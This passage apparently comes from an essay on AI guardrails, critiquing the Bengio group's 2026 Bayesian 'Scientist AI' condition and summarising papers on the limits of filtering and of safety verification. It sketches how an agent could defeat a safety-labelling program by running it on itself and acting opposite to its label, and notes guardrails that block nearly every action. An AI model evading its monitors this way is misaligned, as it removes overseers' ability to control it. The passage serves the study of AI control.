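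Bengio and colleagues defend the same condition in their 2026 paper, though not in response to the draft. Their theories can be computer programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is on the list. But its prior weight may be tiny, because they prefer a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and each bit halves its weight, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-301}$. The guardrail would then keep almost any theory that the data had not ruled out, and might block nearly every action.

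Other objections apply to guardrails in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably filter every harmful prompt for a more powerful system.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for any program that labels agents safe or unsafe, there is an agent whose behavior contradicts its label on every input. The agent runs the program on itself, then acts safely if the label is "unsafe" and dangerously if it is "safe". A cautious program that labels this agent "unsafe" is also wrong, but its mistake is to block an agent that would have done no harm.
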